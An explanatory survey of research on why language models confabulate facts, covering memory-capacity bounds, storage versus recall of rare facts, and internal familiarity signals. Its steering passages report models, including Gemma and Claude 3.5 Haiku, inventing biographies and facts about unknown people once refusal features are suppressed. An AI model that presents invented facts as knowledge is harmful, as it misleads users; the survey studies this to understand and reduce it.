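Guo and Li tested the theory by training small transformers on 15,145 random 15-letter strings, which counted as facts. All other 15-letter strings, about 1.7 × 10²¹, counted as false. The transformers had 8,767, 15,145 or 33,085 weights and output the probability that a string was a fact. Each of the 30,000 training rounds used every fact and an equal number of fresh false strings.

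The trained networks gave many false strings a score near zero, but they scored a visible group of them as high as the facts. The pattern was clearest when the facts' scores clustered tightly. When training put only a quarter as much weight on facts as on false strings, both sets of scores spread out. The theory does not predict this spread, which Guo and Li attribute to the design of the network. Increasing the weight on facts improved recall but sharply increased the share of false strings with high scores.

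The networks used only about 12% more memory than the theoretical minimum for the errors they made. The close match is informative because nobody programmed the networks to behave like a filter. When Guo and Li made facts a larger share of all possible strings, the excess stayed between 12% and 20% at shares of 0.3% and 3%. It rose to between 40% and 45% at a share of 30%, which is far from the sparse case the theory describes.

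In a second experiment, Guo and Li used Qwen3.5-2B, a pretrained language model with about two billion weights. They used a method called LoRA, which leaves those weights unchanged and trains a smaller set of added weights, here between 104,448 and 208,896. The model learned either 10,000 random 13-digit ID numbers or 10,000 real ISBNs, the numbers that identify books. Across twelve runs, it used 14–22% more memory than the minimum, and a group of false numbers again scored as high as the facts.

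Pretraining made the model learn faster but did not noticeably improve the final trade-off, even for ISBNs, which have some structure. Guo and Li built the false ISBNs with real four-digit prefixes and valid check digits, so knowing how ISBNs work was little help in rejecting them, and the model had to memorize which ISBNs were on the list.

In one of the ISBN runs, the model stored 3.44 bits per fact. Even an ideal test with that much memory would accept 9% of the false ISBNs. The added weights held only 0.17–0.27 bits each, compared with about 2 bits per weight in the small transformers, so a model can have much less memory available for a list than its number of trained weights suggests.

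The networks in both experiments could not reject all the false examples, even though each one was labeled as false, an advantage that pretraining does not provide.

### Would a probe do better?

The bound also applies to a probe, which reads a model's hidden states instead of its answers. The model computes its hidden states from the question and its weights, and the probe computes its output from those hidden states. If the weights do not distinguish a false claim from the facts, no later step can. This follows from the data-processing inequality in information theory, which Guo and Li's proof uses to go from the memory in the weights to the scores that the model outputs.

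A probe can separate true statements from false ones better than the model's own answers do. The last layers may lose a distinction that the middle layers still carry, or post-training may have taught the model to answer regardless. The bound applies to what the weights hold, which the answers may not fully reveal.

A probe's own weights can also store facts. A linear probe on a hidden state of 4,096 numbers has 4,097 weights, which hold at most about 65,600 bits at 16 bits each. Spread over a million facts, this adds less than 0.07 bits per fact, which could lower the share of accepted false claims from 25% to about 24%. Spread over only 1,000 facts, it adds more than 65 bits per fact, enough to memorize the whole list. Researchers who test a probe on the examples they fitted it to could get excellent results that reveal nothing about the model. If they test it on other arbitrary facts,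 what the probe memorized doesn't help, because no arbitrary fact is evidence about another.

An outside source avoids the limit. Guo and Li, as well as Xu and colleagues, note that a model doesn't need to store a birthday in its weights if it looks the date up in a database.

### How much memory a network has

Whether the bound matters in practice depends on how many bits a real model has per fact. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small GPT-style transformers on random sequences of tokens, which contain no patterns to learn. They measured how many fewer bits it took to describe the sequences with the model than without it. As the training set grew, this difference rose to about 3.6 bits per weight and stayed there. Storing each weight with 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight.

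The measured figure is lower for facts made up of a subject, a relation and an object. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) searched for the smallest one-layer network that could recall every fact in a random set. That network held between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per weight for sets of 1,560 to 49,920 facts. Some of the gap may be because they required perfect recall, while Morris and colleagues also counted partial knowledge. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which estimates the size of models from the facts they can recall, treats 2 to 4 bits per weight as the plausible range.

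At 2 bits per weight, Llama 3.1 405B could hold about 810 billion bits, enough for the birthdays of 54 billion people at 15 bits each if it stored nothing else. But most of that capacity is not available for rare facts, so the model could still run out of room for them.

One reason it could is that the model may have seen some facts too few times to learn them. In an earlier study by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li, which Basareh and colleagues discuss, models stored 2 bits per weight only when each fact appeared 1,000 times during training, and 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. Basareh and colleagues showed their networks each fact up to 40,000 times, far more often than a model would see a date from a single obituary.

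Facts share limited space in a model's weights with everything else in the training text. Morris and colleagues describe a model with 8 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens, which take up about 7 terabytes. At 3.6 bits per weight, the model can hold 3.6 gigabytes, roughly one two-thousandth of the size of the text. In their experiments on real text, models memorized individual passages until they reached capacity. When trained on even more text, the models stored less about particular passages and more about general patterns.

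Guo and Li argue that models tend to learn patterns over rare facts because a pattern reduces the training loss on many sentences at once, while a rare fact helps with only a few. They cite an experiment in which Pan and colleagues trained models on invented personal profiles. The largest model, with about 253 million weights, answered correctly for only about 40% of the people who appeared four times in training. A model with 7.2 million weights got almost all of them wrong, producing fluent false profiles rather than blanks.

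### Why training keeps arbitrary facts at all

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, explains why a learner that discarded arbitrary facts would be less accurate, even though they take so many resources to learn. Feldman counts a label as memorized if a model predicts it after training on the full dataset but would be unlikely to if that example were left out. By this definition, a model has memorized a birthday if it gives the right date only because its training text included the obituary.

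The argument concerns long-tailed data, in which many rare kinds of example together make up a substantial share. Suppose a collection of bird photographs has only one picture of a certain species seen from below. Such pictures may be so rare that the model will never be given another, in which case memorizing the label gains nothing. Or they may be just common enough that a few more will turn up, in which case memorizing it helps. A single picture isn't enough to distinguish these cases, so the most accurate policy is to memorize the label in both.

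Feldman considers 50,000 kinds of item and 50,000 training examples, where the *i*-th most common kind has a frequency proportional to 1/*i*. About 17% of the examples are then the only ones of their kind. A learner that fails to fit them has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the optimum, which is about 15% in a task with ten equally common labels. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) reports that image and language experiments support Feldman's account, but that it is unclear how far the theoretical settings apply to more typical datasets.

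*Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorizing rare examples also helps a model handle new combinations of them.

### Arbitrary facts look like noise in the data

A learner that could tell which examples were arbitrary might store them exactly and refuse to guess about similar cases. But the training data doesn't mark which examples are arbitrary. Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) study this situation mathematically in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*. Each training example is a list of random numbers with a label of +1 or −1. For most examples, a fixed rule determines the label from the numbers. For the remaining share *ε*, a coin toss determines the label, and these examples play the role of facts. The learner gets the numbers and labels, but isn't told the rule or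 which labels are random.

A learner cannot distinguish the facts from errors in the data. A random label agrees with the rule half the time, so if 20% of the labels are random, 10% of all labels contradict the rule. Starting with labels that all follow the rule and flipping 10% at random would produce the same data. A learner with the exact rule could identify the facts that contradict it, just as "went" is recognizable as an exception to the "-ed" rule for past tense, but it could not identify the half that agree with the rule by chance.

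Whether random labels count as facts or noise depends on how researchers score the learner. Farné and colleagues test it on new inputs, where it should apply the rule, and on the random training examples, where it should repeat the stored labels. Treating the random labels as noise would help with the new inputs but lose about half of the facts.

For a simple linear model, no setting gave good results on both tests. Models with many more adjustable weights did much better. For one of these, kernel ridge regression, Farné and colleagues found the exact balance between the part that captures the rule and the part that can store exceptions. At that balance, the model recalls every fact and applies the rule as well as any model of its type. With one random label in ten and two rule-following examples per input number, its error on new inputs was 20.8%, compared with 20.1% for the best possible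 rule-learner. The ratio between the two errors grows with more data, because the best possible error falls in proportion to 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of examples, while this model's error falls only in proportion to 1/√*n*. No one yet knows whether any network can reach the faster rate and still recall the facts.

Farné and colleagues also ran a version with real photographs. They labeled pictures of cats and dogs by animal but gave random labels to pictures of cars, which made up 1,228 of the 6,144 training images. They trained networks on all the images, froze every layer except the last, and refitted that layer with different settings. In a four-layer network, the setting with the fewest errors on new cats and dogs still reproduced the assigned label of every car in the training set. At its best setting, a two-layer network got some of the car labels wrong, and a network whose earlier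 layers were random and untrained got many wrong. The comparison does not establish that depth made the difference.

So a network can learn a rule and memorize its exceptions even when the training data doesn't mark which is which. But recalling the stored cars is a different task from recognizing that a new car has no predictable label. The network must answer +1 or −1 to any picture, and for a new car either answer would be right half the time. Perfect recall of the facts therefore doesn't show whether the network would treat the new car as unknown.

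### Rules and facts in one budget

Kalai and Vempala saw no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate about facts that follow from patterns. But learning the patterns takes memory that could have held arbitrary facts. Xu and colleagues divide the information in a model's weights into three parts:

*I*(*W*; *S*) = *I*(*W*; *Θ*) + *I*(*W*; *B* | *Θ*) + *I*(*W*; *K* | *Z*).

Here *I* is mutual information, the amount that one thing reveals about another, and a vertical bar means "given". *W* is the weights and *S* is the training set. The first term on the right is the information the weights contain about the rules, *Θ*, such as that a father's mother is a grandmother. The next is the information they contain about the arbitrary facts, *B*, such as that Alice's father is Bob, beyond what the rules reveal. The last is excess memorization. *Z* is the full set of true facts and *K* is the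 selection that entered the training set, so this term measures how much the weights record about which true facts the training text included. For example, they might record whether the text mentioned Alice's grandmother or left her to be inferred, which adds nothing to knowledge about the family.

All three parts have to fit in the same memory. If a model with a total of *C* bits accepts all of its *n* arbitrary facts, the share *β* of false arbitrary claims that it also accepts satisfies

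log₂(1/*β*) ≤ (*C* − *C*_rule − *C*_gen)/*n*.

*C*_rule is the least memory the model needs to identify the rules as reliably as it does. *C*_gen is the least excess memorization that would account for the gap between its performance on training examples and on new ones. Suppose a model has a million bits of memory and 100,000 arbitrary facts to store. If it used all its memory for the facts, it would have 10 bits for each, and its false acceptance rate could be as low as 0.1%. If the rules take 500,000 bits, 5 bits per fact remain, and the minimum rate rises to 3.1%. If excess memorization takes another 300,000 bits, 2 bits per fact remain, and the minimum rises to 25%.

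To test the idea, Xu and colleagues trained transformers with 0.66 million to 18.4 million weights on invented networks of relationships. Each derivable fact followed from two arbitrary ones by a rule, as in the grandmother example. They compared networks with 16, 256 and 6,400 rules, keeping the numbers of arbitrary and derivable training facts the same. They set a cut-off just low enough to accept every true fact, and counted the false versions of arbitrary facts that also passed.

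Models of the same size generally accepted more false claims when they had to learn 6,400 rules than when they had to learn 16 or 256. Larger models accepted fewer, and the size at which they accepted none depended on the number of rules. In a related experiment with 4,096 rules, Xu and colleagues varied the share of derivable facts in the training set from 25% to 95%. Small and medium-sized models generally accepted few false claims only when that share was intermediate, so adding derivable facts to the training text did not always help with arbitrary ones.

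The results agree with the theory in direction, but they are weak evidence that the models ran out of storage capacity. Xu and colleagues did not measure the three terms. Picking one object out of 32,768 takes 15 bits, so the 24,704 arbitrary facts needed about 370,000 bits. At 2 bits per weight, even the smallest model could in principle hold more than three times as much. Adding rules also reduced the number of examples of each, from more than 1,500 with 16 rules to about four with 6,400. Because the cut-off had to admit every true fact, one poorly learned derivable fact could lower it far enough to let in many false claims about arbitrary facts that the model had learned well.

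Rules can save memory too. Basareh and colleagues built sets in which some facts followed from others. For example, if A is B's sibling, then B is A's sibling. For sets of 360 facts or more, recalling these took a smaller network than recalling random sets of the same size. In these sets, derivable facts replaced arbitrary ones, whereas Xu and colleagues added rules and kept the number of arbitrary facts the same. The saving also depended on how well training went. When Basareh and colleagues tuned only the learning rate and batch size, the structured sets needed networks as large as the random ones did.

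### From random claims to real questions

The theory treats all claims as interchangeable until training picks out the true ones, but real claims follow patterns. These patterns let a model store some facts in less memory, so a capacity far too small for birthdays may be ample for countries of birth. Patterns probably also affect which false claims the model accepts. The minimum share of false claims accepted is an average over all possible claims, and a model could meet it while rejecting nearly all the absurd ones and accepting a large share of the plausible ones. A test of confabulation that uses mostly absurd claims would then give far too favourable a result.

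The closed-world assumption also makes the task simpler than the one chatbots face. A real model has not seen every fact, so it makes errors because of missing facts as well as limited memory. A chatbot also usually has to produce an answer rather than judge one. When a user asks for a birthday, the program gives one date out of 365, and whether that date is wrong depends on how the program chooses among the dates the model accepts.

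The proofs also don't determine how training divides a model's memory, which Xu and colleagues list as a limitation of their work. The division matters because some uses of memory prevent far more errors than others. With seven bits per name, a model can recognize the names on a list while mistaking fewer than 1% of unseen names for listed ones. If the training text gives seven facts about each person, this takes one bit per fact and lets the model reject almost all claims about people who aren't in that text. But those seven bits don't help it tell a known person's true birthday from the 364 false ones.

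## Which facts do models store, and which can they recall?

Limited memory restricts how many arbitrary facts a model can store but does not determine which ones. In 2022, two research teams studied whether this depends on how common a fact is, and both found that models mostly fail on rare facts. Newer experiments show that in some of these failures the model did not store the fact, while in others it stored the fact but fails to recall it.

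### Rare facts in the models of 2022

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) estimated how many training documents mention both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. They did this for thousands of questions by searching 2.1 terabytes of text with software that identifies people, places and things. BLOOM-176B, a model with 176 billion weights, answered about 25% of questions correctly when around ten documents mentioned both the subject and the answer, and more than 55% when around 10,000 did.

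People who had the relevant Wikipedia text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, so questions about rare facts don't seem to be inherently harder. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a model with 4.8 billion weights twice, the second time after deleting every relevant document for a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents, but changed little on questions that had few, because the original model already did poorly on those.

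The counts are rough, because only 33% of the 300 documents the team checked by hand contained enough information to answer the question. A count of ten therefore means about three documents that give the answer. The team also discarded questions with a count of zero as probable software errors, so the study does not cover facts absent from the training text.

Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, used the subject's popularity instead, measured by monthly views of its Wikipedia page. Their PopQA dataset has about 14,000 questions on 16 relations, such as a film's director or a person's occupation. GPT-3, the largest of the ten models they tested, answered 35% correctly overall, but only 19% of the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects. A model with 6 billion weights answered 15% of those same questions correctly, so being much larger helped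 GPT-3 little on them.

Fame mattered less when the answer was easy to guess. Accuracy on questions about film directors rose with the subject's fame, but models did well on questions about countries even when the subject was obscure, apparently because names often hint at the country. Models also tended to answer "red" when asked for a color. Some of the 19% may therefore be good guesses rather than recall.

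The two teams disagreed about how much larger models would help. Kandpal and colleagues found that accuracy on rare questions rose steadily with the logarithm of a model's size, but so slowly that they estimated a model would need more than 10¹⁸ weights to match people who could consult the text. Mallen and colleagues found almost no improvement on the least popular subjects. They suspected that other studies had reported larger gains because most of the questions in those studies were about popular subjects.

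### Newer and larger models

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* gives more recent figures, for 201 models released up to June 2026. Its 1,400 questions are divided into seven tiers of obscurity and exclude any whose answers a model could derive by rule. Averaged over the tiers, GPT-5.5 scored 82.6% and Claude Fable 5 scored 80.5%. On the hardest tier, the best models scored about 22–28%, and some of their correct answers were probably lucky guesses. For one type of question in that tier, a model must name a little-cited computer scientist's specialty and one of their papers, systems, employers or co-authors.

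These results help reconcile the two teams' findings. Among models with public weights, a tenfold increase in size added about 30 percentage points on the fourth tier but only about 2 on the seventh. Larger models recall rarer facts, but some facts are always too rare for them. The test exaggerates this pattern somewhat, because a question's tier depends on which of six reference models could answer it. The hardest tier consists of questions that even Gemini 3.1 Pro got wrong.

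Size seems to account for most of the progress in recall. Models with public weights released between September 2023 and June 2026 did not clearly improve at recall over time after controlling for size. Small models became much better at reasoning over the same period. Better training methods can evidently fit more skill into the same number of weights, but not noticeably more arbitrary facts.

A model can score lower without having stored less, because the test gives no credit for either "I don't know" or a wrong answer. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.5% and the later Opus 4.8 scored 61.9%, a drop that *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* attributes mainly to more frequent refusals.

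### Separating storage from recall

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tests directly whether the weights hold a fact that the model fails to give. Calderon and colleagues add the passage in which the fact probably appeared during training, a much stronger cue than Kim and colleagues' rewording of the question.

One of their facts comes from the Wikipedia article on Love and Money, a Scottish band that three former members of Friends Again formed with the bassist Bobby Paterson. To test storage, the researchers give a model the article's opening up to the words "along with bassist" and ask it to continue. In another version, they end the same passage by asking for the bassist's name. To test recall, they remove the passage and ask four short questions, two about who the bassist was and two, in reverse, about which band Paterson formed.

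The model answers each question eight times, and another model grades the answers. The score for question *q* is

*g*(*q*) = correct answers / (correct answers + incorrect answers).

Refusals and partly correct answers count as neither correct nor incorrect. A fact is encoded if *g*(*q*) is above ½ on at least one of the two storage tests, which the model takes without reasoning, that is, without writing text for itself before it answers. A fact is recallable if *g*(*q*) is above ½ on all four short questions, which the researchers run both with and without reasoning.

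The tests covered 2,150 facts and 13 models from OpenAI and Google. By this measure, the strongest models had encoded 95–98% of the facts, but without reasoning they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them.

### Three states of "unknown"

A fact that a model fails to give immediately may be in one of three states: never stored, stored but not recalled even after reasoning, or recalled only after reasoning. The table gives the share of facts in each state for five of the models.

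| Model | Never stored | Stored but not recalled | Recalled only with effort | Recalled directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.6% | 10.9% | 14.9% | 72.2% |
| GPT-5 | 4.0% | 12.2% | 21.5% | 61.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.8% | 17.6% | 17.9% | 56.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.1% | 31.6% | 8.6% | 36.2% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 85.2% | 13.0% | 0.5% | 0.9% |

The remaining facts, at most 1% for each of these models, failed the storage test, but the model gave them correctly after reasoning. It may have inferred them, or it may have stored them without the test detecting it.

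Models differ in whether their wrong answers come mostly from missing facts or from failed recall. Without reasoning, GPT-5 failed to recall about 38% of the facts, and only about one in eight of those had failed the storage test. Gemma 3 1B, which has about one billion weights, failed to recall 99%, and most of those were missing from its weights. Larger Gemma 3 models had far fewer missing facts but more facts that they stored and could not recall.

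The best response also depends on the state. A model should abstain if it never stored a birthday or cannot recall it even after reasoning. If it can recall the date by reasoning, it should do that before saying "I don't know". An experiment that labels a question "unknown" whenever the model answers wrongly mixes all three states. A probe trained on such labels could look inaccurate just because some of the "unknown" facts are in the weights.

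The definitions make the gap between storage and recall look larger than it would seem to most users. A fact counts as stored after one success out of two, but as recalled only after four out of four. GPT-5 passed both questions in the article's direction for 82.9% of the facts it had stored and both reversed questions for 74%, but all four for only about 65%. In large models, 40–50% of the facts that failed the recall test failed only on the reversed questions, so a user who asked in the usual direction would still get those facts.

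The storage test could also be too generous, since a passage of about 100 words might help a model guess. The researchers tried to remove guessable facts, and the strongest models still passed on nearly all facts when the required score rose from 50% to 99%. Conversely, a model that fails may still have stored part of the answer, such as the right decade for a date.

### Rare facts and reversed questions

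For large models, rarity now affects recall more than storage. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most viewed fifth of their Wikipedia pages with facts from the least viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones. It directly recalled 84.6% of the popular facts it had stored, but only 63.3% of the rare ones. In most of the small Gemma models, the storage gap mattered at least as much as the recall gap, so the 2022 explanation of missing knowledge still fits them.

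Almost all the models do worse on reversed questions, a weakness researchers call the reversal curse. A model trained on text that mentions a band before its bassist may be able to name the bassist when given the band, but not the band when given the bassist. When the questions came with four possible answers, however, reversing them no longer made them harder, and nine of the 13 models did better on the reversed version. Calderon and colleagues conclude that models have learned the association in both directions but fail to recall it in one.

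The multiple-choice result also has a simpler explanation. If "Love and Money" is one of the options, a model can go from the band to its bassist, Paterson, the direction in which it learned the fact. It can then choose the right band without having stored a link from Paterson to the band.

Rewording a question without reversing it made no statistically significant difference in any of 104 comparisons between wording close to the Wikipedia text and more natural wording.

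### Why reasoning helps with a simple fact

By reasoning, models trained to do so recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but not recalled directly. They recovered fewer than 20% of the facts that had failed the storage test, which suggests that reasoning mostly retrieves stored facts rather than deriving new ones. The results of *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* fit this explanation, since reasoning helped most on moderately obscure questions and made no difference on the hardest tier.

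Reasoning helped most on the questions where recall was weakest without it. It raised GPT-5's recall by 19 percentage points on reversed questions and 12 on direct ones, which reduced the gap between them from nine points to two. The models trained to reason also became more consistent across repeated answers, so the gains did not come only from lucky guesses. The larger Gemma 3 models, which were instructed to reason but not specially trained for it, produced correct answers to more questions but did so less consistently.

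Reasoning can help a model recall a fact even when the question takes no chain of logic, such as naming a band's bassist. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, found two reasons. One is extra computation, because the network runs again for every token it writes. They replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think.", repeated to the same length. On a set of hard factual questions, accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% with this filler. Over many attempts, however, the model never found as many correct answers with the filler as with real reasoning.

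The other reason is that related facts act as cues. Asked for the tenth king of Nepal without reasoning, the model wrongly answered "Jitari Malla". With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and correctly gave Birendra. Gekhman and colleagues then switched reasoning off and supplied the related facts from that list, leaving out the answer. The model still answered correctly, but it did not when given filler text of similar length instead.

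Reasoning can also introduce false facts. On the hard factual questions, final answers were right 41.4% of the time when every fact in the reasoning was correct, and 26.4% of the time when at least one was false. Part of this gap arises because harder questions lead to more errors in both the reasoning and the final answer. Among attempts at the same question, the gap was smaller but in the same direction.

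Which facts a model recalls "only with effort" depends on how it is prompted and trained. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (Ma and Hewitt, 2026) found that reasoning models do not use their best reasoning for recall by default. Telling them to think step by step improved their answers to trivia questions, although they need no such instruction for mathematics. Further training improved recall again. Some facts that seem out of reach today may therefore become recallable without the model storing anything new.

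### Recognizing a person and recalling a fact about them

A model can recognize a name without recalling the fact a user wants. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* gives the example of Hackergame, an annual computer-security contest at a Chinese university. In May 2024, GPT-4o recognized the contest but invented the names of its challenges. By February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could list nineteen real challenge names from the 2023 contest.

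*The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (Li and Shi, 2026) measures recognition with a score called NameRank. Li and Shi give 36 models only the name and a short description of a person or thing, and ask for whatever the models can say about it. Another model checks each reply for at least one specific, correct fact that is hard to guess and not given away by the description. NameRank is the share of the 36 models that pass. Invented people and tools scored 0.02 or less, so a higher score is good evidence of memory.

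NameRank is designed to be easier than a question about one fact. A model that can name a researcher's best-known program but not her birthday gets full credit on NameRank and none on a birthday question. The reverse can happen when the fact is easy to guess, such as the country of somebody the model does not recognize.

Li and Shi tested language models on 4,685 people and things. Working researchers averaged a score of 0.40, and gold medalists from the International Mathematical Olympiad only 0.12. Nobel laureates in physics scored 0.98, but that does not mean that 98% of the models could give a laureate's date of birth. The person or thing being tested explained far more of the variation in scores than the model did, so the models mostly failed to recognize the same names.

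Models often recognize a piece of work better than its maker. The software library Tianshou scored 0.78, while its creator, Jiayi Weng, scored 0.22. In many pairs, models mentioned the work when asked about the maker but left out the maker when asked about the work. This asymmetry resembles the reversal curse, although Li and Shi attribute it to training text that discusses tools more often than the people behind them. Under either explanation, a model that recognizes a name may still fail to recall the particular fact that links it to something else.

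### From Wikipedia to singletons

The finding that the strongest models store over 95% of facts comes from a favourable sample. Calderon and colleagues chose Wikipedia because developers are likely to prioritise it in training, and they selected facts that even small models might have stored. Their "rare" facts come from pages with few readers, but other websites copy and paraphrase Wikipedia, so even these facts may appear many times in the training text, unlike a date of birth published only in one obituary.

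Experiments with invented facts suggest that a model usually retains little from seeing a fact once. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026), researchers inserted such facts into the training text of models with 360 million weights. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose quickly over the first 300 appearances and levelled off at around 1,000. *Facts in Stats* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which each appearance slightly raised the probability the model assigned to an invented fact, but the gain faded unless the fact came up again. Larger models learn more from each appearance, so we cannot use these results to estimate what share of facts seen only once a current model retains.

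A singleton that stays in the weights may still be hard to recall, because it appears only once in the training text and so has only one wording. *Facts in Stats* also discusses controlled experiments in which models could answer questions about a fact only if the training text had stated it in several ways.

It is also hard to establish that a fact is a singleton. Kandpal and colleagues counted documents that mention both names, but many such documents do not state the fact. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) points out that searching for an exact sentence misses copies with different punctuation or line breaks, so a sentence found once may have had many near-copies. Outsiders cannot use either method on models such as GPT-5, because the developers do not publish the training text.

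Researchers could run the storage test on a model whose training text is public. They would search that text for dates of birth that appear only once, allowing for different wordings, then give the model each obituary up to the date. If that part of the obituary does not reveal the date, a model that has not stored it will rarely guess the day and month correctly.

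## Can a model tell a familiar name from one it has never met?

Recognizing a name can take less memory than storing a person's birthday, so a model that can store few facts about people could still distinguish familiar names from new ones. Researchers have found a signal of name familiarity in several families of models by examining the hidden state at the last token of a name or at the end of a short question about it. In some of these models, the signal affects whether the model declines to answer.

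### Directions for known and unknown names

A single number in a hidden state usually means little by itself, because the network represents many properties as overlapping patterns across the whole list. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that splits a hidden state into parts that are easier to interpret. It converts the hidden state *x* into a much longer list of numbers called latents, nearly all of which are zero for any given token, and then rebuilds the hidden state from them:

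*x* ≈ *b* + *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + …

Here *a*₁ is the value of the first latent, *d*₁ is its direction (a fixed list of numbers as long as the hidden state), and *b* is a constant. Training minimizes the reconstruction error plus a penalty for every latent that isn't zero. The penalty keeps the number of latents used per token small, and as a result many latents each track one recognizable property, such as the sentiment of a sentence. Researchers can also steer the model by adding a multiple of one latent's direction to the hidden state while the model runs.

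In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used existing autoencoders to search for latents that respond to familiar or unfamiliar names. They studied the 2-billion-weight and 9-billion-weight versions of Google's Gemma 2, and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They took the names of nearly 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and asked the models for facts about each, such as a player's birthplace or a film's director. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They dropped the names in between, which makes the two groups easier to separate than names in ordinary use.

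The researchers scored each latent by the share of known names on which it was active minus the share of unknown names. They did this separately for players, films, cities and songs, and chose the latent whose lowest score across the four was highest. This favours a latent that works for all four kinds of name over one that works only for players. They reversed the subtraction to find a latent for unknown names. The best latents were in the middle layers. In the smaller Gemma model, the known-name latent was active on "LeBron James" and "12 Angry Men", and the unknown-name latent was active on "Wilson Brown" (an invented player), "20 Angry Men" and the misspelling "Michael Joordan".

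A further test used 283 titles of songs released after the models' training data ended. The unknown latent was active on 53% of the titles in the smaller Gemma model, 55% in the larger one and 76% in Llama. The known latent was active on 6%, 22% and 13%, respectively. The unknown latent was active more often than the known one, as expected, but it missed almost half of the titles in both Gemma models. Some of the titles may have appeared in the training text in other contexts, so some of the misses may not be errors.

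### Steering a model towards refusal

The chat version of Gemma 2 declines some questions, for instance by replying that it has no access to real-time information. Ferrando and colleagues asked it 100 questions about unknown names while steering it at the last token of the name and the tokens that end the user's message. Adding the unknown direction raised refusals in the smaller model to almost 100%. Adding the known direction lowered refusals slightly and could make the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, whom it otherwise declined to discuss.

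The steering was strong, since the added numbers were about twice as large overall as the hidden state. This shows that the direction can control refusals, but a model might never use it that strongly on its own. A second experiment is better evidence of ordinary use because it adds nothing to the hidden state. The researchers edited the weights so that no layer could write along the unknown direction, and refusals fell sharply. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama, where adding the known direction did not lower refusals at all.

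The autoencoders were trained on the base models, whereas the chat versions learned to decline such questions in post-training. Post-training therefore seems to have connected a signal already present in the base models to a new behaviour.

The signal may also affect recall. A transformer's attention heads copy information from one token to another. In the smaller Gemma model, certain heads in later layers copy facts from a name to the end of the prompt, such as "NBA" and "basketball" from "Kawhi Leonard". These heads give less weight to unknown names, and adding the unknown direction reduced that weight even for known names. In the larger Gemma model, the best unknown latent reduced the weight significantly more than a random latent in only one of ten comparisons, but the second-best did so in nine.

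Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, later found a clearer effect both ways in a newer model, Gemma-4-12B. Subtracting the average hidden state for unfamiliar athletes from the average for famous ones gave a direction for familiarity without an autoencoder. Moving the hidden states towards "unfamiliar" raised refusals about famous athletes from 24% to 100%. Moving them towards "familiar" lowered refusals about obscure and invented athletes from 73% to zero, and the model wrote fluent biographies of them. Random shifts of the same size produced no refusals and ruined the text. The direction came from the same athletes used in the test, so the effect on other names could be smaller.

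### A default that familiar names switch off

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small chatbot model from 2024. The researchers broke the model's activity into features, which resemble the latents of a sparse autoencoder, and traced which features strengthen or suppress others.

The model declines by default, because the chat format alone activates features for being unable to answer, and a name activates features for an unfamiliar name unless something suppresses them. If the question is which sport Michael Jordan plays, features for a known entity become active and suppress both sets of features. Features specific to Jordan then lead to "basketball", as does the word "sport" in the question, which makes the names of sports more likely in general. If the question is about Michael Batkin, whom the model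 doesn't recognize, the default features stay active and the model declines.

Anthropic tested this account by changing the features directly. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features, or suppressed the features for an unknown name or for being unable to answer, the model consistently replied that Batkin plays chess. The invented answer may have the right form because the route that starts from the word "sport" doesn't depend on who the person is.

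The same error can happen without any intervention. In one case, the model recognized an author's name but could not recall the author's papers, and when asked for one, it gave a false answer. The familiar name had activated known-entity features, which suppressed the default even though the model had no fact to supply. The switch responds to the name, which is only a proxy for whether an answer is available.

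The method captures only part of the network's computation, even for short prompts, and some of its results may be artifacts of the tools. The account also comes from a few traced examples, so it explains how such an error can arise but not how often it does.

### Predicting accuracy from a name

A model usually has some facts about a person and lacks others, so familiarity should be a matter of degree. In *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, Gottesman and Geva (2024) trained a probe called KEEN (Knowledge Estimation of ENtities) to predict what share of questions about a subject a model would answer correctly.

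The model processes the words "This document describes", followed by the subject's name, without generating any text. KEEN averages the hidden states at the last token of the name over three layers about three-quarters of the way through the network. The predicted accuracy is σ(*θ* · *z*), where *z* is the rescaled average, *θ* is a list of learned weights, and σ maps the result to between 0 and 1. Gottesman and Geva used 3,472 subjects from PopQA, with about five questions each, and tested the probe on subjects it had not been trained on.

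Across six models with up to 13 billion weights, KEEN's predictions correlated with actual accuracy at 0.58 to 0.68. Squaring these figures shows that the probe accounted for between a third and just under half of the variation in accuracy between subjects. Some of the rest is chance, which no probe could predict. If a model's true accuracy on a subject is 50%, for example, its score on five questions typically varies by about 22 percentage points.

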